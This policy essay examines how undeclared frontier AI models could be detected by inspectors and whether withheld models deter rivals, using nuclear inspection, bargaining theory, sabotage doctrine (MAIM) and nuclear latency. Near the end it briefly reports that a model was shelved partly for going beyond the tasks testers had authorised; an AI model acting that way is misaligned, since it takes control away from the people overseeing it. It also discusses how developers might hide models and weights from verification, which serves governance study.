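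Even 6% is demanding, because the 40% figure is uncertain. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors count the days each chip was active and compare them with the days the declared work should have taken. The company above has 9 million chip-days. Suppose it declares 3.1 × 10^26 operations, and inspectors assume that its engineers can't do better than 40% of full speed. The declared work then seems to fill all the available time. If the engineers secretly reach 44%, they finish it in about 8.2 million chip-days and have enough time left for another 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

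Inspectors could assume 50% to be safe, but then an honest company that ran at 40% could not explain a fifth of its chip time. Power measurements can narrow the range, but the energy a chip uses per operation varies with the calculation, the temperature and the chip's age. Baker and colleagues think that methods based on outside sensors suit agreements that can tolerate significant error.

Better training methods make the problem harder every year. A developer could now build a much stronger model than GPT-4 with the same amount of computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, after three years a developer will need only 2.5 × 10^24 operations for what once took 2 × 10^25. That is 0.8% of this company's 90-day total. A fixed threshold would therefore miss increasingly strong models, and lowering it each year would cover more ordinary research. Baker and colleagues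 conclude that no such threshold can work indefinitely. They see verification as a way to learn about the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

### Models trained before the accounts begin

Compute accounting can't detect a model that the developer trained before the scheme started. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. To run it, the owner must load the weights into the chips' memory. At 80 gigabytes per chip, 13 chips can hold the weights, and 16 leave some memory for the computation. Sixteen chips are 0.016% of the 100,000 in the example, far too few to show up in the accounts.

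The accounts still limit what the owner can do with the model. Ten thousand copies would need 160,000 chips, so inspectors might notice if the owner used the model to do the work of a large research staff. They would probably not notice a few copies looking for flaws in an enemy's software. Baker and colleagues concede that a model may be dangerous even if it does not run at scale. They think only the most intrusive methods, which let inspectors see the code and data on every chip, might catch such small-scale use. Shavit warns that once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware.

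Inspectors could try to reconstruct past training from invoices, electricity bills and old computer logs. There is a precedent for this in nuclear inspection.

### South Africa's uranium

In September 1991, South Africa agreed to put its nuclear material under IAEA inspection, and the following month it declared what it had. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to check that the declaration was complete. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, people had long claimed that the country might have a weapons programme. IAEA inspector Demetrius Perricos said, "Correctness is not good enough, completeness is where we need to go," in an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory. He recalled that the agency had begun to see the limits of its older approach.

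The inspectors worked from a material balance. An enrichment plant separates uranium into a small amount of enriched product and a large amount of depleted uranium. It neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, the isotope that these bombs need, so

U-235 fed in = U-235 in the product + U-235 in the depleted uranium + losses.

If the right-hand side comes up short, the plant may have made more enriched uranium than its owner declared.

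A small error in a large quantity can hide a lot, as with chip utilisation. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contain about 711 kilograms of U-235, and produces 99 tonnes of depleted uranium. If the depleted uranium is 0.30% U-235, it contains 297 kilograms of U-235, but at 0.35% it contains 347. An error of 0.05 percentage points could therefore hide 50 kilograms, twice the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

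IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports an apparent discrepancy in the accounts of the pilot plant that had made the country's highly enriched uranium. The agency thought poor accounting might explain it, because the plant had no formal programme for measuring depleted uranium, which its managers considered nearly worthless. The declared output agreed with operating records and electricity use, and the inspectors found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete. Over the next year they examined many thousands of records and substantially reduced the discrepancy, according to IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993).

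Then, in March 1993, South Africa's president announced that the country had once had nuclear weapons. It had completed six devices and begun a seventh. Before the inspections started, it had dismantled them, melted down the enriched uranium and returned it to the civilian stockpile that it then declared. The declaration seems to have covered all the material, but it didn't show that the uranium had once been in bombs. In 1992 the inspectors visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, and correctly reported no evidence of a nuclear test there. According to the 1993 report, South Africa had dug two test shafts at the site in the 1970s.

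Some AI developers may have better records than South Africa did, since data centres meter their power and cloud companies bill customers for chip time. But inspectors can look for uranium that has left a plant and weigh it, whereas computation leaves no such material behind. If inspectors can't account for a tenth of a developer's chip time from old logs, that time may have gone on failed experiments or on a secret model, and the only physical difference may be a file on a drive. South Africa kept the uranium from its bombs under IAEA inspection, so inspectors could notice if any went missing, but a developer can delete a model's weights in front of inspectors and secretly keep a copy.

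South Africa also opened every site the inspectors asked to see and had kept records from the 1970s, although the rules required only five years' worth. An AI developer that deleted its old logs, even for innocent reasons, would leave inspectors with much less to work from.

### People who know

Employees can remember a model that no surviving record mentions. Baker and colleagues counted the people credited in the papers on several older models and found 287 for GPT-4 (without Microsoft's staff), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The number of potential witnesses is higher, because builders, suppliers and accountants may also know something. But a company can give a secret project to a few loyal people and tell everyone else a cover story. Hiding a project this way will get easier as AI takes over more of the work.

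Employees who know of an undeclared model may have good reason to stay silent. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law. But it doesn't require companies to list their models, so an employee who knows only that a model hasn't been disclosed may have no violation to report. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, for reasons that involved sharing information with outsiders, may also discourage others from speaking up.

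Under an international agreement, a government might try to stop its own citizens from talking. Baker and colleagues suggest that all the relevant employees make regular visits of equal length to an office the inspectors control, so the employer can't tell who reported something. Inspectors could show each employee the part of the declaration that covers that employee's work and ask whether it is right. An engineer might then expose a false entry without knowing what it was meant to hide. Rewards could encourage people to come forward but also to make false accusations, so inspectors should pay only for information they can confirm elsewhere. Baker and colleagues are unsure whether any of this would work against a state that chose its accomplices carefully.

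Outsiders can also learn of a model by accident. On 26 March 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed the existence of Claude Mythos. Two security researchers had separately found a draft blog post about it in a public store of files, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished items. Anthropic's publishing system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, according to *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic blamed the exposure on human error.

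The draft said that Anthropic had finished training Mythos and that it was larger and more capable than the company's Opus models. It also warned that Mythos was far ahead of other models in cyber capabilities. When Fortune asked, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model and described it as the most capable the company had built. The public learned of Mythos 12 days before the official announcement, though Anthropic's staff had been using it widely for a month. The leak was good evidence that the model existed, but the claims about its abilities still came from Anthropic itself.

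The Mythos leak happened because Anthropic was preparing to tell the public about the model. A company that wanted to keep a model secret would have no reason to draft a blog post about it, so this kind of accident is least likely for the models that are hardest to find. Other accidents don't depend on a launch. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at Elon Musk's xAI. That gave outsiders a minimum count of xAI's internal models, which the Mythos leak did not do for Anthropic's, although some of the 52 may have been minor variants.

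Anthropic had more lapses that spring. Days after the Mythos report, it accidentally released the source code of its programming tool Claude Code, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026). In April, unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos itself by guessing its location (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Such lapses make it hard for a company to keep a widely used model secret for long, but a lack of leaks doesn't show that no secret model exists.

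Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared models by recruiting a developer's staff as informants, intercepting its messages or breaking into its computers, without waiting for an accident or asking for permission. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. But publishing the evidence may expose its source, and if a government keeps it secret, other countries have to take the accusation on trust. Countries with weak intelligence services would have to rely on those with stronger ones, which may have reasons to accuse a rival or say nothing about an ally.

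## Whether an unreleased model can deter a rival

A perfectly hidden model can't deter a rival, because a rival that doesn't know about it has no reason to change its plans. Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. In 1960, Henry Kissinger described deterrence as capability multiplied by will multiplied by belief, as Holmes (2020) recalls in *Article Review 145*, so there is no deterrence if any of the three is zero. Capability is the means to carry out a threat, will is the readiness to do so, and belief is the rival's confidence in both.

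Willingness to use an AI model against a rival is harder to judge than willingness to use a missile, because a private company usually holds the model's weights. Anthropic, for example, doesn't threaten foreign states, and a government that wanted to use Anthropic's model in a conflict would need the company's cooperation or the legal power to compel it. A rival therefore has to guess what the company and its government would do together.

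The owner of an unreleased model could try to deter a rival in two ways. In deterrence by punishment, the owner threatens to hit back, for example by using the model to break into the rival's power grid. In deterrence by denial, the owner makes the rival's attack likely to fail, for example by using the model to find and repair flaws in its own software. Punishment depends on convincing the rival of the threat beforehand, while denial depends less on what the owner says, since a rival can find out for itself that its attacks no longer work.

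### Why a rival discounts a bare claim

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational states ever fight, given that war costs both sides something they could save by settling. In his example, two states are dividing $100, and a war over the whole sum would cost each $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side at least $31.

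The trouble starts when the two sides disagree about who would win. Let p be A's estimate of its own chance of winning and r be B's estimate of its own. A won't accept less than 100p − 20 and B won't accept less than 100r − 20, so no split satisfies both if

100(p + r) − 40 > 100, which means p + r > 1.4.

A secret model can make war more likely. Suppose that A trains a model that raises its real chance of winning from 50% to 95%, and keeps it secret. A then wants at least $75. B doesn't know about the model, so it still thinks its own chance is 50% and wants at least $30. Together they demand $105, which is more than the $100 at stake, so there is no peaceful bargain left that both would accept.

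A could tell B about the model, but A would also gain from making the same claim if it had no such model. If B gave way whenever A made the claim, A would always make it, so B has no reason to give way. Fearon shows that when a state loses nothing by making an announcement, the announcement generally leaves the other side's behaviour and the risk of war unchanged. He allows an exception for states that deal with each other often enough to build a reputation, which might help a developer whose past claims have proved true.

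An announcement can be informative if it involves a sacrifice that a weaker state might be unwilling to make. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances. Withholding a model from sale is expensive, and Amodei says that Anthropic lost much of its lead by doing so. But it is poor proof of the model's power, because a company bluffing about a mediocre model gives up less revenue than one that has an excellent model.

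In Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Japan and Russia, Japan had military strength that it couldn't use in bargaining. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan and refused to make serious concessions. Japan's chief of staff put the odds of winning at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply said so. Explaining the war plan might have been more convincing, but it would also have helped Russia defeat it. Britain, Japan's new ally, had a better idea of Japan's strength than Russia did. The owner of a withheld model could easily end up in the same position, with allies that have tested the model and a rival that has only heard about it.

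Even with better information, states may go to war because they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain, which is Fearon's other main explanation for war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to a race for superintelligence and considers the trust problem more serious. A weaker state might know exactly how strong its rival's model is and still attack, because it expects the rival to demand more once the next model is ready.

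### When states reveal secret weapons

Some military capabilities, unlike tanks, may stop working once a rival learns about them, because they depend on a weakness that the rival could repair. In *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long call these clandestine capabilities. They expect a state to be more willing to reveal one if it could duplicate the capability by other means and if it doubts that the rival can respond effectively.

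*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) contrasts a military capability that the United States kept secret with one that it revealed. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command systems. It kept the programme secret, apparently because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications. The essay suggests that the Reagan administration may have been willing to reveal the interceptions because they were useful but not unique, and because changing the communications would have been expensive for the Soviets.

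A state may hide a capability at one time and reveal it at another. In the 1960s the US Navy could track Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret because it expected the Soviets to find a remedy if they learned of it. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the Soviets built longer-range missiles so that their submarines could stay near home. By the 1980s the Americans had regained some of their ability to track the submarines and spoke about it openly, even in congressional testimony, because they now believed the Soviets would have great difficulty building quieter submarines whatever they learned. Long says in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast interview, that these disclosures were fairly effective in shaping the competition.

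Long thinks such disclosures are most useful in peacetime. In a major war, a state uses the weapon. In a crisis, a rival that sees the weapon may back down, repair the weakness it exploits and raise the dispute again two years later. The owner has then lost the weapon and gained only a delay, unless it secured something lasting, such as a settlement, while the rival was still vulnerable.

A state may also be able to show what a weapon does without showing how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s by letting the Soviets learn that the technology worked while feeding them false details about it. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Rivals may also spend money on defences against a weapon they only partly understand, a further benefit that Mahnken describes in *Selective Disclosure*.

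Holmes, who reviewed Green and Long's article, adds that total secrecy can make a weapon worse, because its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. A model that only a few cleared staff may use would have the same problem.

### Demonstrating a model that finds software flaws

Cyber weapons are among the hardest weapons to demonstrate. A rival may not believe that the owner can enter its network unless the owner names the flaw it would use, but the rival can then fix that flaw, perhaps within days.

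The owner of a model that finds flaws in computer systems could reveal a few of them as proof and keep most of its ability to attack. The rival could repair those flaws, but the model may soon find others. The owner might send the rival details of three flaws in the rival's own systems, or let the model attack a test network that both sides had built.

The demonstration would still help the rival defend itself. The rival would learn what kind of flaws the model finds, and it could disconnect important systems, rewrite old software or search its own code with the best model it has. These measures take much longer than repairing a single flaw, but they would also protect against flaws that the owner never mentioned.

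Using a model for defence reduces its value for attack. When Anthropic's partners fix a flaw that Mythos Preview found in widely used software, nobody can exploit that flaw on updated systems, including those in China. A government that wanted to use the model as a weapon would want to keep some of those flaws secret.

### Working out whether to reveal

Suppose that a secret model would be worth 100 to its owner in a conflict, that there is a 10% chance of such a conflict, and that the rival's countermeasures would remove 80% of the model's value if the owner revealed it. The expected cost of revealing the model is

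100 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 8.

Suppose revealing the model loses the owner 8, successful deterrence is worth 20, and deterrence succeeds whenever the rival believes the model is real. If the chance of belief is 60%, revealing the model has an expected benefit of 12, for a net gain of 4. At 30%, the expected benefit is 6, for a net loss of 2. The owner breaks even at 8/20, or 40%.

The share of value lost depends on what the owner has to show. Here it ranges from 30%, when the rival can respond only slowly, to 100%, when the capability depends entirely on one flaw the rival can fix.

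| Share of value lost | Cost of revealing | Net gain at 30% belief | Net gain at 60% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 80% | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| 100% | 10 | −4 | 2 |

Independent verification helps because it can raise the rival's belief without exposing much more about how the model works. In the middle row, if a trusted test raises belief from 30% to 60%, the owner can gain 4 by revealing the model, compared with nothing by staying silent. It should therefore accept a loss of up to 4 from the test, whether in money or leaked secrets. If the test leaked enough to the rival to remove all of the model's value, the owner would lose another 2 but would still do better by revealing the model than by staying silent.

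In a crisis, both the chance of conflict and the value of deterrence rise. If the chance of conflict rose to 25% and nothing else changed, the expected loss from revealing the model would be 20, and the owner would break even only if the rival was certain to believe the disclosure. If the rival had a 60% chance of believing it, deterrence would have to be worth more than 33 for the owner to gain from revealing.

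The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the possibility that a rival that believes the model is real might escalate instead of backing down. Suppose revealing the model has a 20% chance of provoking a theft or a faster arms race, with a loss of 25 for the owner. The expected loss of 5 turns the net gain of 4 into a loss of 1. The reaction to Mythos Preview suggests that this possibility deserves attention.

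### How the two governments reacted to Mythos Preview

By May 2026, Chinese officials had evidence about Mythos Preview, including Anthropic's system card and its hashes of undisclosed flaws, the partner companies' use of the model, and AISI's test results. A suspicious government could dismiss much of this as the word of an American company, its business partners and a close American ally. But Chinese experts could test the flaws for themselves once Anthropic revealed them.

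People in both countries appear to have found the evidence convincing. Days before President Trump's visit to China that month, the Los Angeles Times reported that alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing had prompted officials to quietly discuss reviving talks on an emergency channel for AI. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the Trump administration had not previously seemed very interested in such talks. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair". *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was also considering a government review of new models before release.

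This was a change from 2024, when the two governments met in Switzerland. American participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side had treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. The governments did agree later that year to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

Before Mythos, senior officials had plenty of reports about AI but often didn't know what to make of them. *AI and International Security*, a February 2026 paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju et al.), quoted an expert who said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Mythos may have narrowed the belief gap by giving officials a specific model and a specific danger to think about.

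China's concern grew over the summer. In August, unnamed sources said officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and wanted to know why Anthropic was denying China access for ordinary purposes. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* adds that officials were preparing sanctions on American AI companies in case Washington acted against Chinese ones. In September a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantage in AI to hold back other countries. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry also criticised Amodei for urging Washington to keep its restrictions on chip sales.

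This is fairly good evidence of belief, although much of it comes from unnamed sources and from Americans describing what Chinese people think. It isn't evidence that Mythos deterred China, because none of these reports identifies an action that China had planned and then dropped for fear of the model. The reports also don't mention an American threat to use Mythos, and Anthropic said that it withheld the model to keep it away from attackers.

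Interest in an emergency channel also has other explanations. Governments set up such channels because they fear accidents and misunderstandings, which can happen even if neither side wants to attack. Both sides may also have wanted an advantage in the talks. Sullivan said Beijing sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which China says it is behind and uses this to win concessions.

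If anything, China's actions suggest that alarm led it to compete harder. Chinese companies continued to release powerful models, including one from Moonshot AI in July that was said to rival some of the best American ones. These releases show that Mythos didn't frighten the companies into stopping, but not that it provoked them, since they would probably have done the same if Anthropic had never trained it.

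Successful deterrence is hard to observe because the deterred act never happens. Public evidence can't rule out that China cancelled a hacking operation in May because it feared retaliation with Mythos, but only Chinese records or a well-placed official could reveal this.

### Deterring the builder

A rival may also want to deter a model's owner. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten one another's AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each state holds back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because it knows that its rivals would sabotage the project.

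The sabotage could begin quietly, with hackers or insiders who spoil a training run so that the finished model performs badly. If that failed, a rival could attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to allow inspections and to agree on an escalation ladder, so that each side knows which response to expect. Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the argument assumes great powers would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival and would use force to stop it.

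MAIM doesn't depend on the owner's good faith. The threat is at least physically plausible, because a large training run lasts months and an attack during that time could destroy or delay the work.

#### After training ends

Much of this changes once the developer has a finished model. The developer can then keep copies of the weights in several places, and it needs only one to survive. If a saboteur has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each copy, and the chances are independent, it has about a 59% chance of destroying all the copies if there are five, and about 12% if there are twenty. The saboteur would also never know whether it had destroyed every copy.

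An attacker could still stop the owner of an unreleased model from running thousands of copies or training a successor, since both take many chips. But sabotage would do little against a state that ran only a few copies to look for flaws in a rival's computer networks.

A rival might do better to steal the finished model than to attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that a developer could protect weights against a superpower. If they are right, a rival that missed its chance to sabotage the training could copy the model and remove much of the owner's advantage. But that would leave two states with the dangerous model, whereas MAIM aims to prevent anyone from building it.

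The threat of sabotage is strongest before the model is ready, when outsiders know least about what it will be able to do. If a rival waits for proof of the model's capabilities, copies may already exist.

#### Detecting the moment to act

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on states observing each other's progress towards superintelligence, and that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit.

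An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point compares detecting an unreleased model with detecting the first Soviet nuclear test. In the days and weeks after the explosion, American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive particles in paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that the Soviets had the bomb until they saw further intelligence. A model that crosses an important threshold releases nothing comparable to those particles. Its developer may need months to understand what the model can do, and a rival may well learn of a withheld model only after its owner has put it to use.

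MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also criticises the red lines, the points at which sabotage is supposed to begin, as unclear and impossible to monitor. "A bid for dominance" describes a state's intention, and the same training run could serve to make medicines or to plan an attack. States could instead agree on a measurable limit, such as a level of log-perplexity, but a rival would need access to the weights to check it. MIRI also doubts that sabotage would deny a state its progress, and expects the high stakes and uncertainty to make each side's calculations unstable.

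A simple calculation shows how unreliable an alarm could be. Suppose that there is a 5% chance in a given year that a state has crossed the red line. Its rival's intelligence service raises an alarm in 80% of the years when it has, and in 10% of the years when it hasn't. The probability that an alarm is correct is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 30%.

A rival that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about 70% of the time. If it waited and a second, independent warning came, the probability that the alarm was correct would rise to about 77%, but the training run might finish in the meantime.

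Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They say capable states would probably threaten sabotage, and that the right measures could make this impulse less dangerous. MIRI partly agrees, and credits *Superintelligence Strategy* with recognising that states won't simply accept the consequences of unrestricted AI development.

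The reply is persuasive as a prediction that states will threaten sabotage, but weaker as a defence of MAIM's stability, because a state may feel compelled to make the threat and still misjudge when to carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that if superpowers can steal a developer's weights, their spies can probably also read its test results and internal messages. That would make surprises less likely. But a developer that discovered the spies might move its work somewhere more secret, and its rival might take the move as preparation for a bid for dominance.

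MAIM also affects when an owner would reveal a model. A state that announced a powerful model during training would invite sabotage while the project was most vulnerable. If it waited until it had several hidden copies, it could reveal the model at much less risk. States that fear sabotage therefore have a reason to hide their training runs, although MAIM only works if their rivals can see those runs.

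## Nuclear latency compared with a model in reserve

Political scientists say that a state has nuclear latency if it could build a nuclear bomb but has not done so. Some of these states have tried to gain influence from this ability alone. In 1977 General Ivan Kukoč of Yugoslavia warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia had reactors and a small plant for extracting plutonium, but no bomb.

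The owner of a withheld AI model also holds back something it could use, so the theory of latency might apply to it. Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, describes three ways in which a state without a bomb might deter others:

- It can threaten to build a bomb, which its rivals would dislike even if it never used one.
- It can threaten to build a bomb after a war starts and then use it.
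- It can leave rivals unsure whether it already has a bomb.

In early 1991, American commanders were unsure whether Iraq had a nuclear device, and General Norman Schwarzkopf feared that it might use one against his troops. The United States attacked anyway, and Iraq turned out to have no bomb.

### Fuhrmann's three conditions

The state must first be able to make fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. This is by far the hardest step. Countries have taken about ten years on average to produce significant quantities, and of the eighteen that tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, only seven succeeded. A state with most of this work left can't deter much, because an attacker may win the war or destroy the plants before the state has a bomb.

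An active plant also gets rivals' attention. In the early 1980s, Belgium could have built a bomb about as quickly as Argentina. Argentina's work on fissile material worried other governments. Belgium had stopped such work, and Fuhrmann finds no sign that anyone thought about a Belgian bomb.

A state's threat to build a bomb is also believable only if something vital is in danger, because building one is very expensive and would probably bring sanctions. When Russian military planes briefly crossed Japan's airspace in 2006, for example, nobody expected Japan to build a bomb in response.

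Finally, the state must reassure its rivals that it will stay unarmed if they leave it alone. A rival that expects the state to build a bomb regardless has nothing to gain by holding back and may attack before the bomb is ready. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a state seriously considered attacking another's nuclear plants for this reason.

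To test the theory, Fuhrmann and his colleagues identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024), a talk about his book of the same name, describes what happened to pairs of rival states between 1946 and 2010 when one gained the ability to make fissile material. If that state was not racing to build a bomb, the pair's voting at the United Nations became 8 to 12% more similar over at least the next six years. If it was racing, their voting became 10 to 32% less similar. Latent states that showed restraint also had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build bombs.

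Votes at the United Nations are an indirect measure of influence, and a state that shows restraint may already have been on better terms with its rivals. Fuhrmann used statistical methods that compare similar pairs of states before and after the change, which reduces this second problem but can't remove it. He also used historical records to classify each programme as restrained or not, whereas rivals at the time had to guess.

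Iran shows how much that guess matters. In April 2025, Fuhrmann judged in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* that Iran had the technology to succeed, but noted that some American and Israeli officials believed it was determined to build a bomb. In June, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

### Whether getting closer to a bomb helps

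The political scientist Tristan Volpe studies a different use of latency, in which a state demands something in return for not building a bomb. Japan used its civil nuclear programme in this way to press the United States for the return of Okinawa. In *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017), he argues that such a state must convince the other side both that it will build a bomb if refused and that it will stop if it gets what it wants. Each step towards a bomb makes the threat more believable but the promise to stop less believable.

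Suppose the other side believes the threat with probability x and the promise with probability 1 − x, and the bargain needs both. The chance of success is then roughly x(1 − x), which is 25% when x is 0.5 and 9% when x is 0.1 or 0.9. On the NPS Foundation's website, Volpe describes the same pattern in his historical cases as an upside-down U, with the best bargaining position around the ability to produce fissile material.

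Fuhrmann thinks that being closer to a bomb improves deterrence, provided that the state can still reassure its rivals. The two views are partly compatible, because a state that only wants to deter others needs less trust than one that wants something in return for a promise.

Other researchers see little benefit in latency. The political scientists Mehta and Whitlark found that it did not deter attacks and instead attracted pressure from other states, including American sanctions. Fuhrmann and a colleague had earlier found a deterrent effect using a different research design, so the result seems to depend a good deal on method. Fuhrmann replies that such studies test whether latency works in general, when it should work only under certain conditions. That is a fair point, but a theory with more conditions is also easier to fit to data from a few dozen countries.

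The list of latent states is disputed. Sagan (2010) complained in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* that journalists, diplomats and scholars had exaggerated how many countries could build a bomb quickly. Overall, the evidence suggests that latency sometimes modestly benefits states that nobody suspects of racing for a bomb, and that it is dangerous for the rest.

### Weaponless deterrence and the race to rearm

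In *The Abolition* (1984), the writer and disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell proposed that all nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. An accident or a false alarm could no longer start a nuclear war, but an aggressor would still know that its victim could rearm and retaliate. Schell called this weaponless deterrence. The strategist Michael Mazarr developed the idea in the 1990s under the name virtual nuclear arsenals. He thought it had enormous potential but conceded that nobody had yet worked it out well enough to make a final case for it.

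Critics objected that a crisis would start a race to rearm. In Fuhrmann's account of the debate, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected states to rush to build weapons for fear that another state would finish first. The winner could then threaten the others, or attack them before they caught up.

How dangerous the race is depends on how long one side would be armed alone. Suppose that A needs a days to rebuild a weapon, B needs b days, and B notices what A is doing after d days. A then has the only weapon for

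d + b − a days.

If A and B both need 30 days to rebuild their weapons, and B notices 20 days after A starts, A has a 20-day monopoly. If inspectors raise the alarm after 2 days, the monopoly lasts 2 days, which gives A little time to defeat a large country. But if B needs 60 days to rebuild, A is armed alone for 32 days even with the same inspectors. The scheme therefore needs good inspection, rivals that can rebuild at similar speeds, and factories in B that can survive an attack by A.

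Schell answered his critics that leaders would learn to look a few moves further ahead, as experienced chess players do, and would see that aggression still ended in annihilation. Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, thought it unwise to count on such foresight everywhere. Fuhrmann adds that critics have mostly shown that latent weapons deter less than real ones, not that they deter nothing. But his evidence comes from a world in which some states had bombs, so it can't show what would happen if all of them gave theirs up.

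### Comparing the stages

Building a nuclear weapon and building an AI model go through roughly similar stages.

| Stage | Nuclear weapon | AI model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Physics, engineering and bomb design | Training methods and experienced researchers | Much AI knowledge is public and has everyday uses |
| Material | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Chips, data and electricity | A bomb uses up its material, but the same chips can train many models and run them |
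| Assembly | Turning the material into a warhead | Training, which produces the weights | A second warhead needs more material, but a second copy of the weights costs almost nothing |
| Delivery | Fitting the warhead to a missile or aircraft | Running the model and connecting it to the systems it will work on | A missile has one purpose, but a model runs on ordinary data-centre equipment |

A state with an enrichment plant is at the material stage. It still has to decide to build a weapon, produce enough fissile material and assemble the warhead. A developer with a finished model has completed the assembly stage, so its model is closer to a warhead in a storeroom than to an enrichment plant. The developer can load the weights onto chips and start using the model the same day.

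Fuhrmann makes the same distinction for nuclear weapons. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has the bomb, but he does not count it as latent after 1967, when it is widely thought to have assembled its first one. By that standard, a developer that says nothing about a finished model resembles Israel more than Japan, which could build a bomb but has not.

Nuclear latency is more like the ability to train a powerful new model than like holding a trained one in reserve. A country with skilled researchers, a large data centre and good data has done the slowest work in advance, much as Japan has for a nuclear weapon. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 1999 that Japan could build a bomb within a year. A large training run takes months, so the delay is roughly similar.

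Fuhrmann's theory fits a country that could train a frontier model but has chosen not to. The leading American and Chinese developers instead train one model after another, so a threat to train a stronger one wouldn't frighten anyone who already expects it. In Fuhrmann's terms, these are unrestrained programmes, for which he found the least benefit and the most danger.

The difference between the stages also undermines an AI version of Schell's plan. Suppose that A and B delete their strongest models but each keep the ability to train a new one in 90 days. If A secretly keeps a copy, it needs no time to rebuild, so a is zero. B is then at least 90 days behind, even if it notices on the day A starts using the model. A state could hide a warhead too, but inspectors might notice that uranium was missing, while secretly keeping a copy of the weights leaves nothing missing.

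### What a stored model needs before use

Comparing a withheld model to a stored warhead may overstate how ready the model is. The owner can load the weights quickly, but needs other things before the model can be useful in a conflict.

The owner of a model in reserve needs chips to run it. The 16 chips in the earlier example are enough for a few people to use the model, but checking a whole country's important software might take thousands of copies. The owner would have to take the chips for those copies from its customers or researchers.

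It also needs people who know how to use this particular model well and can tell when it has gone wrong. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it went beyond the tasks that testers had authorised. A government sending a limited warning to a rival would take a large risk by using such a model.

Then the model has to reach the systems it is meant to attack or protect. For defence, the owners of those systems must let it read their code, and engineers must test each repair before they install it. A power company may take weeks to do this, however quickly the model finds the flaw. For attack, the operators need a way into the rival's networks, and the most important ones may not be connected to the internet.

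The owner should also test the model against current targets. AISI's results for Mythos Preview on a simulated network are weak evidence of how it would perform on a real network with different software and alert defenders. A test from last year is even weaker evidence, because both the network and the defenders have changed.

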